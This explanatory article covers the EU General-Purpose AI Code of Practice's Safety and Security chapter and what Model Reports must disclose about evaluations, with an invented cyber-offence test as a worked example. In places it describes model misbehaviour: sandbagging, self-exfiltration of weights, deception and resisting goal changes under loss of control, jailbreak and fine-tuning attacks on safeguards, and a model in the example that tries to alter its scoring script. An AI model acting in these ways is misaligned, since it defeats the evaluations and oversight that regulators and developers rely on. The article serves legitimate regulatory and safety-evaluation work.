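# Model reporting duties in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

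## The law behind the reports and the documents the code asks for

In a Safety and Security Model Report, the developer of a highly capable AI model explains to the European AI Office what the model can do, how the developer tested it, and why the remaining risks are acceptable. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The duty to write a Model Report comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 and which companies sign voluntarily. The code is public, but the reports go to the AI Office in confidence, and no signatory has to publish one in full.

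### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act applies some duties to every general-purpose AI model and heavier ones to the most advanced. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. Large language models are a familiar example. The Act distinguishes the model from the AI systems, such as chatbots, that companies build on it. The company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is its provider.

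The heavier duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines narrowly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build on a model to their customers. Even a serious harm falls outside this definition if a much weaker model could cause it just as easily.

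One of two ways a model can enter the category under Article 51 is by having high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Capabilities are hard to establish before a model is finished, so the Act also uses a measure that a provider can calculate in advance. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. A processor performing a thousand trillion of these steps per second would need about 317 years to reach that total, so developers run many thousands of processors in parallel. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros and described the developers of such models at the time as a handful of companies.

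The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, even if its training stayed below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission has explained that its criteria include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and the model's access to tools. Article 51(3) also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10^25.

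Providers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it if they place a model on the EU market. These duties still apply if a company offers the model only as part of a larger product. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to models that a company uses internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. But a business that fine-tunes someone else's model does not automatically take on all of a provider's duties.

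### What the Act requires and what the code adds

Article 55(1) places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces alongside the Act's definitions. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

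The obligation for a provider to send the AI Office a report on each model before release comes from the code, not from that list.

A code of practice under Article 56 is a set of commitments that spells out how a provider can meet duties the Act states in a sentence or two. Thirteen independent experts developed this one with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, address all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is relevant only to a limited number of providers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*,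 by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, governs Model Reports and sets out ten Commitments, divided into numbered Measures. Appendices and a glossary supply the detail.

Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request) is published. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and would have more to explain than a signatory. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers. Following the code creates no such presumption, and Samwald and colleagues write in the code's opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory with a complete Model Report could therefore still be in breach of Article 55.

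### When the duties begin

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) shows that the chapter on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a little over three weeks after the Commission published the code. The exception was Article 101, on fines for providers of these models, which applied from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's other enforcement powers, such as requests for information, access to models and recalls, began on the same day. Providers therefore had binding duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them.

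If a provider placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to make the model comply with the AI Act. At the end of 2026, for example, a model released in September 2025 must already comply, while the provider of one released in June 2025 still has about seven months.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in certain regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the provisions that set the dates for general-purpose models.

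The amendment changed the standing of codes of practice. The original Article 56(6), which Springlex (2024) reproduces, allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" within the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that settles how a law applies. The amendment removed that power, and with it any effect general validity might have had on companies that had not signed. According to recital 41 of the amendment, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and confer no presumption of conformity. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, and publishes its assessment.

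The same regulation made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. So the AI Office will often supervise a company's chatbot as well as receive its Model Report.

### The risks a signatory must examine

A Model Report is only as broad as the list of risks behind it. Commitment 2 of the code obliges signatories to draw up that list for each model, and Appendix 1.4 settles part of it in advance. Every signatory must examine four "specified systemic risks", whatever its model was built to do:

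- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors who want to design, acquire or use such weapons, or by increasing the harm they could achieve.
- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Among the possible origins in the appendix are misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the autonomous creation of other AI models.
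- Cyber offence. A model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, by automating steps such as finding vulnerabilities and writing the programs that exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation. A model could help to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions. The appendix gives particular weight to long exchanges and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

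Loss of control and chemical or biological accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, so a developer cannot assess these risks only by asking what a criminal could do with the model.

Measure 2.1 also requires a structured search for systemic risks beyond these four, starting from five broad types that follow the wording of the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories must draw on a long list of examples, which includes major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure, discrimination, the concentration of power, child sexual abuse material, and risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment and non-human welfare. They must also take into account what they know from monitoring their models in use, from past incidents and near misses, and from information that the AI Office has sent them.

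The signatory then decides which of these candidates are systemic risks for the model. It weighs the three elements of the legal definition together with features that make a risk worse, such as how fast harm could unfold, how hard it would be to reverse, and how likely it is to set off other risks. It also considers the sources of the risk, which the code sorts into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do), and affordances (what its setup makes possible, such as access to tools or extra computing power). For each risk it judges systemic, Measure 2.2 requires scenarios of how the harm might come about.

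Signatories have discretion here. A company must consider public mental health, for instance, but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. It may not drop cyber offence from its list, however weak the model is at programming. As a check on this discretion, Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to describe its search for risks in the Model Report, so that the AI Office can examine how it arrived at its list.

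### Five kinds of document

The Model Report is one of five kinds of document that signatories produce. They differ in purpose and in who receives them.

| Document | Place in the code | Purpose | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Commitment 1 | Sets a company's general method for assessing and limiting systemic risks | AI Office, unredacted |
| Model Report | Commitment 7 | Applies that method to a particular model and justifies going ahead with it | AI Office, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise |
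| File kept for request | Measure 10.1 | Preserves the technical detail and the decisions behind the assessment | AI Office, when it asks |
| Serious incident report | Commitment 9 | Informs authorities about harm involving a model, its causes and the response | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| Published summary | Measure 10.2 | Gives outsiders a shortened Framework or Model Report, where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | The public |

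A signatory writes the Framework before it places the model on the market. The company defines its systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of risk based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it would need once a model reached each tier. It also explains who in the company is responsible for which risks, when during development it will run lighter tests, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and to give its assumptions and uncertainties.

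The order of the two documents matters because a developer that chose its criteria after seeing the test results could fit the criteria to the results. Signatories may still revise a Framework, but each revision needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. They must also review the Framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market.

Signatories also keep a file, available to the AI Office on request, with information too detailed for a Model Report. For example, it describes the model's architecture in detail, where the report gives only a high-level description. The file also covers how the model fits into AI systems, as far as the signatory knows, and describes the evaluations and safety measures in detail. Signatories keep it for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. They must also be able to show the AI Office their key decisions on risk and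 their reasons for choosing particular methods, but they can wait for a request before collecting that material in one place.

Serious incident reports have separate, much shorter deadlines, which start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Under Measure 9.3, the signatory has two days to make an initial report if the model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage. It has ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for infringements of fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough for the deadline to start running.

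The initial report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause can follow. While the incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Samwald and colleagues add that filing such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The signatory may also have to revise its Model Report if the incident materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable.

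Article 55(3) applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to the information companies submit, including trade secrets. A Model Report may refer to an earlier submission instead of repeating information the AI Office already has. A single report may cover several models when the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others.

### What goes into a Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 fix the contents of the report.

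| Measure | Subject | What the signatory provides |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Model description and behaviour | The model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and affordances; how the company developed it; its present and expected uses; its versions; a specification of how it should behave |
| 7.2 | Reasons for proceeding | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, including safety margins; the conditions under which that justification would fail; an account of how the company decided to proceed |
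| 7.3 | Risk identification, analysis and mitigation | The search for risks and the resulting estimates; evaluation methods, results and sample outputs; the access and resources that testers had; safety and security measures; development plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 | External reports | Available reports from independent external evaluators and security reviewers; reasons for the choice of evaluator, or for having none |
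| 7.5 | Changes to the systemic risk landscape | Information that helps the AI Office understand whether the model changes systemic risks in ways that matter for how companies assess and mitigate them |

Model evaluations supply much of the evidence for Measures 7.2 to 7.4. In the rest of the report, the company tells the AI Office what it tested and what it plans to do next.

Under Measure 7.1, the signatory explains how it trained the model, what data it used, and how the model differs from its other models on the market. It also describes the versions it offers, since two versions can have different safeguards and therefore different risks. Its account of the model's uses must include any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A flaw in a model that checks other models could carry over into their assessments.

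Measure 7.1 also requires what developers often call a model specification. The signatory must state which principles the model should follow, how it should rank different kinds of principles and instructions when they conflict, and on which topics it should refuse requests. The signatory must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user input. The AI Office can compare the behaviour described in the specification with the behaviour in the test samples, which helps it tell malfunctions from design choices.

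Most of the report describes an existing model, but Measure 7.3(4) covers future development. The signatory gives a high-level description of the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including any other AI systems. It also describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and what new safeguards it plans for them. Under the code's recitals, the AI Office is to treat information about future developments as subject to change, but it still gives the regulator some warning before a more capable model arrives.

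Under Measure 7.5, signatories should report developments that matter beyond a single model. One of the code's examples is an architecture that yields the same capabilities for far less computation. Such a finding may hardly alter the risk of the model in the report, but it would mean that other companies could soon build comparable models cheaply, and it would weaken the link between computation and capability on which the 10^25 threshold depends. Other examples are newly found scaling laws (regular relationships between, say, the computing power that goes into a model and its performance) and training techniques that make it easier to spread the work across distant computers. Signatories should also report if the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces on the way to an answer, has become harder for people to read, because some safeguards depend on reading it.

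Commitment 7 allows small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger "small mid-cap" enterprises, to include less detail in a Model Report to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. The allowance is based on Article 56, which requires reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity between participants. The recitals of the code mention that such companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but Commitment 7 contains no exemption, so a small signatory must still produce a report with every part in the table above. The AI Act did not define either kind of enterprise until July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council added definitions that refer to existing Commission recommendations. Few companies are likely to need the allowance if training a model of this class costs close to the tens of millions of euros that the Commission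 estimated in 2024, though a young company with few staff and wealthy investors could well qualify.

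## What must be said about evaluation methods and results

Measure 7.3(1) sets out most of what a signatory must report about its tests. Point (d) covers the estimates of systemic risk, point (e) the results and methods of the model evaluations, point (f) samples of what the model did during those evaluations, and point (g) the access and resources of the people who ran them. A model evaluation is a test that the signatory uses to assess a systemic risk by examining what a model can do, tends to do or brings about.

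The code largely lets signatories choose their tests. Measure 3.2 gives question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, practical tasks and red-teaming (in which testers attack the model to make it misbehave) as examples. It also lists human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model, and model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a harmful trait so that researchers can study it. Signatories must still include open-ended testing, because a fixed set of questions can only reveal behaviour that someone thought to ask about. The tests must also cover the relevant modalities, including images or speech if the risk comes from them.

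### An invented cyber evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's network on its own. It writes 40 tasks, each set in an isolated, simulated company network, and runs the model ten times on each, for a total of 400 runs. The table shows how the developer could report this evaluation briefly or in full. All the figures are invented.

| Point in Measure 7.3(1) | Thin entry | Full entry |
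|---|---|---|
| (d) Risk estimates, with safeguards and with the model fully elicited | Cyber risk is moderate with our safeguards in place. | High for the fully elicited model, which succeeded in 31% of runs. Moderate with safeguards: 3% in ordinary use, 13% when skilled testers tried to get round them. |
| (e) All relevant results | The score on the network test | That score, results from two earlier versions of the test, a public benchmark on writing exploits, an open-ended exercise, and a round that the team stopped because of a software fault |
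| (e)(i) How the developer conducted the test | Automated runs in a secure environment | Ten runs on each of 40 tasks, with dates, software versions, faults and repeated runs |
| (e)(ii) Tests and tasks | Realistic network attacks | Each task starts from an ordinary employee's account and ends at a protected file. Two tasks appear in full. No human defenders take part. |
| (e)(iii) Scoring | Success rate | A script checks for a code word from the protected file. Six refusals count as failures; counting them as successes would raise the score from 31% to 32.5%. |
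| (e)(iv) Elicitation | Industry-standard elicitation | A version without refusal training, fine-tuned on similar tasks, with hacking tools and up to 10 million tokens (word fragments) per run; checks for deliberate underperformance |
| (e)(v) Comparisons | Below expert level | Twelve professional security testers succeeded in 55% of attempts, with eight hours for each. The developer's previous model scored 17%. With a tenth of the tokens, the new model scored 18%. |
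| (f) Samples | Five final answers | Five complete runs chosen by a random number generator, and all eight runs in which the model tried to alter the scoring script |
| (g)(i) Internal team | An expert team with full access | Five people, 23 business days, the model's weights and chains of thought, a stated computing budget, and the requests that the company turned down |

Every thin entry is true, but some would probably still fall short of the code, since "industry-standard elicitation" hardly describes how the team elicited the model. The code sets no minimum length for a description, though, and a company could defend several of the other entries.

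### How the developer ran and scored the test

In point (e), Samwald and colleagues first require "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". A company may not report only the most reassuring of several relevant tests. The wording also doesn't limit the duty to the final round of tests before release, so results from lighter tests during development, and from tests that went badly, belong in the report if they help to explain the risk.

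Reports need to describe the tasks in a test because its name can mislead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. One of its examples is the report on OpenAI's o3 model, for which OpenAI turned a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Such a change can improve a test, but readers can't then compare the new score directly with published scores on the original.

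Scoring also involves judgement. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a public document about the model and its tests. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses a task in a capability test, it is unclear whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the model's abilities, while counting them as failures would risk missing some. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI does not identify it in the card as a choice about which error to prefer, rather than a technical step.

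In the invented evaluation, how refusals are scored barely matters for the version without refusal training, which refused only six times. It would matter a great deal for the version with safeguards, which refuses often. A refusal by that version is also evidence that the safeguards work, so it could count as a success in a test of capability and as a failed attack in a test of safeguards. A description of the scoring must therefore state what question the score is meant to answer.

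McCaslin and colleagues' checklist is a good guide to what else belongs under this heading. It includes the number of questions, the origin of the grading criteria and, if people did the grading, how often they agreed with one another. If another AI model did the grading, developers should name it and report whether anyone checked its grades. The code requires only a description of "how the model evaluations were scored".

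### Drawing out the model's full abilities

A low score can mean that a model is weak or that the testers failed to draw out what it can do. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Its examples are giving the model more computing time and better tools and prompts, fine-tuning it, and changing its scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps.

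The code also sets two minimum levels for elicitation. The company's elicitation must match both what the relevant misuse actors could achieve and how people are likely to use the model, including any tools that products built on it will have. The actors come from the risk scenarios that the company writes under Measure 2.2, so a scenario about a lone amateur sets a much lower minimum than one about a well-funded criminal group. Readers therefore need to see the scenario to judge the elicitation. The code separately requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which limits how much a company could gain from a modest scenario.

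Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them. The main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, perhaps because it has detected that it is being tested. The code does not prescribe how to check for this. One method is to fine-tune the model on similar tasks, because a sandbagging model may improve sharply after very little training.

Point (d) requires the company to compare the systemic risks with safety and security measures in place to the risks with the model fully elicited. In the example, the success rate falls from 31% to 3% when the safeguards are on. The higher figure shows how dangerous the model could be if someone removed the safeguards or stole the weights. The gap between the figures shows how much the company depends on its protections. A company that reported only 3% would hide both. According to McCaslin and colleagues,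 earlier research had found that some public model reports gave results only for models with safeguards already applied.

The comparison concerns risks, however, and a test score alone does not give the probability or severity of harm. The signatory must estimate both under Measure 3.4, in words or numbers. It may write "high without safeguards, moderate with them", or give a range of percentages for the probability and a range in euros for the damage. Verbal estimates are harder to check because two companies can mean different things by "moderate".

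Appendix 3.3 covers tests of safeguards. The more a company relies on a safeguard to judge a risk acceptable, the broader and deeper the tests of that safeguard must be. They must include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (using prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions) and fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model to stop refusing). The company must consider how well its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has already got round them, and how likely they are to become less effective. In the example, the success rate rises from 3% in ordinary use to 13% under attack. A determined criminal's success rate would be closer to 13%, and a team with more time might find better attacks than the testers did.

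### Comparing the scores

A success rate means little on its own. Point (e)(v) requires comparisons with human performance (where applicable), between versions of the model, and between evaluation settings.

A human baseline is informative only if the reader knows who the humans were. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that some model reports described scores as above the human average without making clear how expert the people in the comparison were. In the invented evaluation, the thin entry "below expert level" is correct on one measure, since the professionals succeeded in 55% of their attempts and the model in 31% of its runs. But if the model solved 22 of the 40 tasks at least once in ten tries, its score on that measure would also be 55%, and an attacker who can run a model cheaply will try again. A full entry would give both of the model's figures so the AI Office can consider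 which one fits the scenario.

Comparing versions shows how quickly the risk is growing and which release accounts for most of it. In the code's glossary, "model" normally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used, and those with few or no safeguards, so a company cannot meet this requirement by reporting only on the least risky version.

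The evaluation settings deserve as much attention. The example model scored 18% with a million tokens per run and 31% with ten million. Its score was evidently still rising with the budget, so 31% may not be its limit. A developer that tested only with a million tokens would have reported a model hardly better than its predecessor, which scored 17% with ten million.

### Whether the results can be trusted

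Appendix 3.1 requires model evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour". Samwald and colleagues divide this standard into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The standard applies to the full assessment that a company must carry out before release and repeat in certain circumstances afterwards, but not to the lighter tests during development.

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test and free of flaws that could undermine it. The glossary's suggested ways to show this include large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, statistical tests, close reading of the model's outputs, and keeping test questions out of the training data. Canary strings can help with the last of these. They are unusual character sequences that authors put in test files so that developers can find those files and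 remove them from the training data.

The margin of error depends on what is counted as the sample. If the developer in the example treats its 400 runs as independent, the margin around 31% is about 4.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. But ten runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so a fairer calculation treats the 40 tasks as the sample. Because the successes are concentrated in 22 of those tasks, the margin could easily be around 11 points. Measure 7.3 does not mention margins of error, although McCaslin and colleagues' checklist does. The strongest argument that a signatory must report them is that Measure 7.3(1) opens by requiring "any information relevant to understanding" the results.

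External validity is how well a test predicts behaviour outside it. A company can support it by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. The network in the example has no human defenders, so a well-guarded company might be safer than the score suggests. But the model also works alone in the test, and a criminal who could step in whenever it got stuck might do better. Evidence from actual use can help. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a meeting of the code's signatories on 17 July 2026, where the AI Office presented ways to complement pre-release tests with data on how people use a model.

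An evaluation is reproducible if someone using the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. Public reports usually omit details needed for this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and exact measure in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside party both reported on the same thing, the outside party provided 16.6% of these settings and the developer none. When several organisations published results for the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

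These were mostly general benchmarks in public sources, so the figures do not measure how companies document tests of dangerous capabilities, let alone what they put in confidential Model Reports. But they suggest that developers are not used to recording such settings for outsiders. Anka Reuel, a lead author, was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code.

Companies sometimes have a good reason to leave details out of public documents, since a precise account of a biological or cyber test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give such details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it. The risk of helping an attacker is mostly not a reason to omit details from a Model Report, because the AI Office receives the report in confidence. The glossary lists the secure release of test data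 and code to the AI Office as one of several ways to show reproducibility. A company may choose another, such as a successful reproduction by an independent party.

### The team, its access and its time

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. It suggests several signs of this expertise, such as a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience, the design of a widely used or published and peer-reviewed evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. A good programmer with no background in network security would not be enough for the cyber evaluation.

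The team must have adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The team must also receive relevant information, such as the system prompt and past results, and enough computing power, staff and engineering support. Samwald and colleagues mention support for finding software bugs and refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is.

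The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This period has to cover designing or adapting the test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. It is not a strict minimum, so a company that reuses a well-tried test might justify two weeks, while one that invents a new method may need much longer. McCaslin and colleagues describe a fast-moving industry in which teams often test and review models under intense time pressure, which raises the risk of errors.

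Point (g)(i) lets the AI Office check these conditions, because it requires the Model Report to describe the access and other resources that the internal team had. A similar rule covers outside testers. If the team had six days, the report should include that. The point does not expressly require the team's qualifications, so a signatory could report only the number of staff and record their expertise in the file it keeps for the AI Office.

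### What five samples can reveal

Point (f) requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, because a score does not show how the model behaved in reaching it. In the cyber evaluation, the natural sample is a trajectory, the record of the steps the model took in one run. The AI Office can learn much about typical runs from five trajectories: whether the tasks were as realistic as described, whether the scoring made sense, and whether the model failed because it lacked skill or because a tool was broken.

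Five samples are poor at catching rare behaviour. In the example, the model tried to alter the scoring script in eight of 400 runs, or 2%. A random run is free of this behaviour with probability 0.98, and five random runs are all free of it with probability 0.98^5, or about 0.904. The chance that the samples contain at least one such run is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096,

or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the AI Office would need n runs such that 0.98^n is no more than 0.05, and the smallest such number is 149. That assumes a very large number of runs to draw from. With only 400 in total, 124 would be enough, because each harmless run that somebody draws leaves a higher share of worrying ones behind.

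If a worrying behaviour does not appear in five random runs of an evaluation, the AI Office can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 45% of runs, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05. A behaviour that occurs across evaluations is easier to detect. A report on 20 evaluations would contain at least 100 samples, and if the behaviour occurred in 2% of runs in every evaluation, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 87%.

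The code also requires the signatory to include any trajectories that "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk", whether or not the random draw picked them. If the AI Office asks, the signatory must supply a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples from a relevant evaluation. Under these rules, all eight attempts to alter the scoring script should probably be in the report. They bear on loss of control as well as cyber offence, and if any of them had worked, some of the model's successes would have been false.

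Both remedies have limits. The company can only include runs it has noticed, and 400 long trajectories take a lot of reading, even with another AI model to search them. The company also decides which runs matter. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but five unremarkable ones give it little reason to. The code does not define a sufficiently large number, but the calculation above can be used to choose one. An official who wants a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would need to ask for 299.

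The signatory draws the samples itself, and the code does not require it to explain how. A full entry would describe the procedure well enough for an inspector with a list of all the runs to repeat the draw. The code also leaves unclear whether "outputs" include the model's chain of thought, which may contain the only sign that a model was deliberately underperforming.

### The file behind the report

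The AI Office receives everything described so far without asking, except further samples. It must also request the file that providers keep for ten years under Measure 10.1. This file adds a detailed description of the evaluations, including their results and strategies.

This file covers more evaluations than the Model Report, and in more detail. Point (e) covers the results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, while Measure 10.1(3) covers all the model evaluations the signatory conducted under the chapter. A test the signatory considered irrelevant and left out of its Model Report should therefore still appear in the file. The AI Office could compare the two to find out what the signatory had omitted and ask why.

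| | Model Report, Measure 7.3(1) | File, Measure 10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI Office receives it | Without asking | On request |
| Evaluations covered | Those relevant to understanding the systemic risks | All those conducted under the chapter |
| Description of methods | Conduct, tasks, scoring, elicitation and comparisons | Detailed description, including strategies |
| Samples | At least five from each relevant evaluation; more on request | Not mentioned |
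| Reasons for choosing a method | Not listed separately | Justifications for relying on a best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative method |

In the cyber example, the report might print two tasks in full and summarise the rest. The file would describe all 40, explain why the team chose them, and record the prompts the team tried and abandoned. Measure 10.1 requires the company to describe the evaluations but does not expressly require it to keep the raw records of each run. The duty to supply more samples on request implies that the company must keep them for some time, but point (f) sets no period. An inspector who became suspicious of a model after five years could therefore find a detailed account of the test but no trajectories to check it against.

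The file also has a firmer legal basis than the report. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the drafters, reproduces a note from the code's Transparency chapter that Measure 10.1 covers the documentation required by Annex XI, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, so a company that has not signed the code must still give the AI Office equivalent documentation.

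The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55, which include model evaluation.

### Who decides what is relevant

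Several of the duties depend on terms that the code does not define precisely. A signatory interprets them first, when it writes the report. The AI Office may disagree and ask for more, and it can run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The EU courts would make the final decision in a dispute. In practice, the signatory's initial interpretation matters most, because the AI Office cannot easily question the omission of a test it does not know about.

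"Relevant" is the most important of these words because it limits both the results in point (e) and the evaluations from which the company must draw samples. A company might argue that a test with an early version is irrelevant because the final model behaves differently, or that readers learn nothing from an inconclusive result. Both arguments will sometimes be right, but they would also let a company leave out a test that worried its own staff.

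Two provisions weaken the case for leaving a result out of a report. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so the list in Measure 7.3(1) is not exhaustive. Recital (i) asks signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. On that reading, a result is relevant if it would change a careful reader's view of the risk, even if the company discounted it. Recital (c) gives companies an argument for reporting less, since it makes the level of detail in reports proportionate to the risk. A short entry is therefore easier to defend for a model that fails every cyber task than for one that solves a third of them.

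"Where applicable" has a narrower effect because it qualifies only the comparison with human baselines. The comparison makes no sense for some tests, such as whether a model tries to copy its own weights. For others it is possible but expensive, as when a company would have to pay a dozen security professionals for days of work. The code does not settle whether high cost makes a baseline inapplicable, and point (e)(v) does not require a company that omits one to explain why. McCaslin and colleagues fill this gap in their standard by asking developers without a human baseline to explain its absence and offer another point of comparison.

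The glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best method at a given time. These companies therefore have a large say in best practice, but the state of the art has to go further, so a company cannot defend a weak method simply by showing that its competitors use it. The code does not list state-of-the-art methods, and the forefront moves quickly. A signatory may have to justify its choice of method under Measure 10.1, but only if the AI Office asks. Recital (a) also accepts a less advanced method where it can conclusively rule out the risk.

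Research on public documents suggests that developers use this kind of freedom very differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes bare assertions about internal tests as minimal disclosure. Substantial disclosure adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and comprehensive disclosure means full internal reports with red-teaming transcripts and results on safeguards. Measure 7.3 falls between the upper two levels because it requires methods, a comparison with and without safeguards, and a handful of transcripts. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that technical categories of information were present in more than 90% of 100 model cards, while safety-critical categories were often present in fewer than half. Many of those cards served other purposes, so a signatory's confidential report may be much better.

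The most direct criticism of the code's rules comes from *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026. It concludes that providers have "considerable discretion" in how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that their results are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. This is a serious problem for a regulator that receives reports from several companies. If one developer's model scored 31% on its private cyber test and another's scored 45% on a different one, the regulator could not tell from the scores which model is more dangerous. GovAI recommends a standardised format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks.

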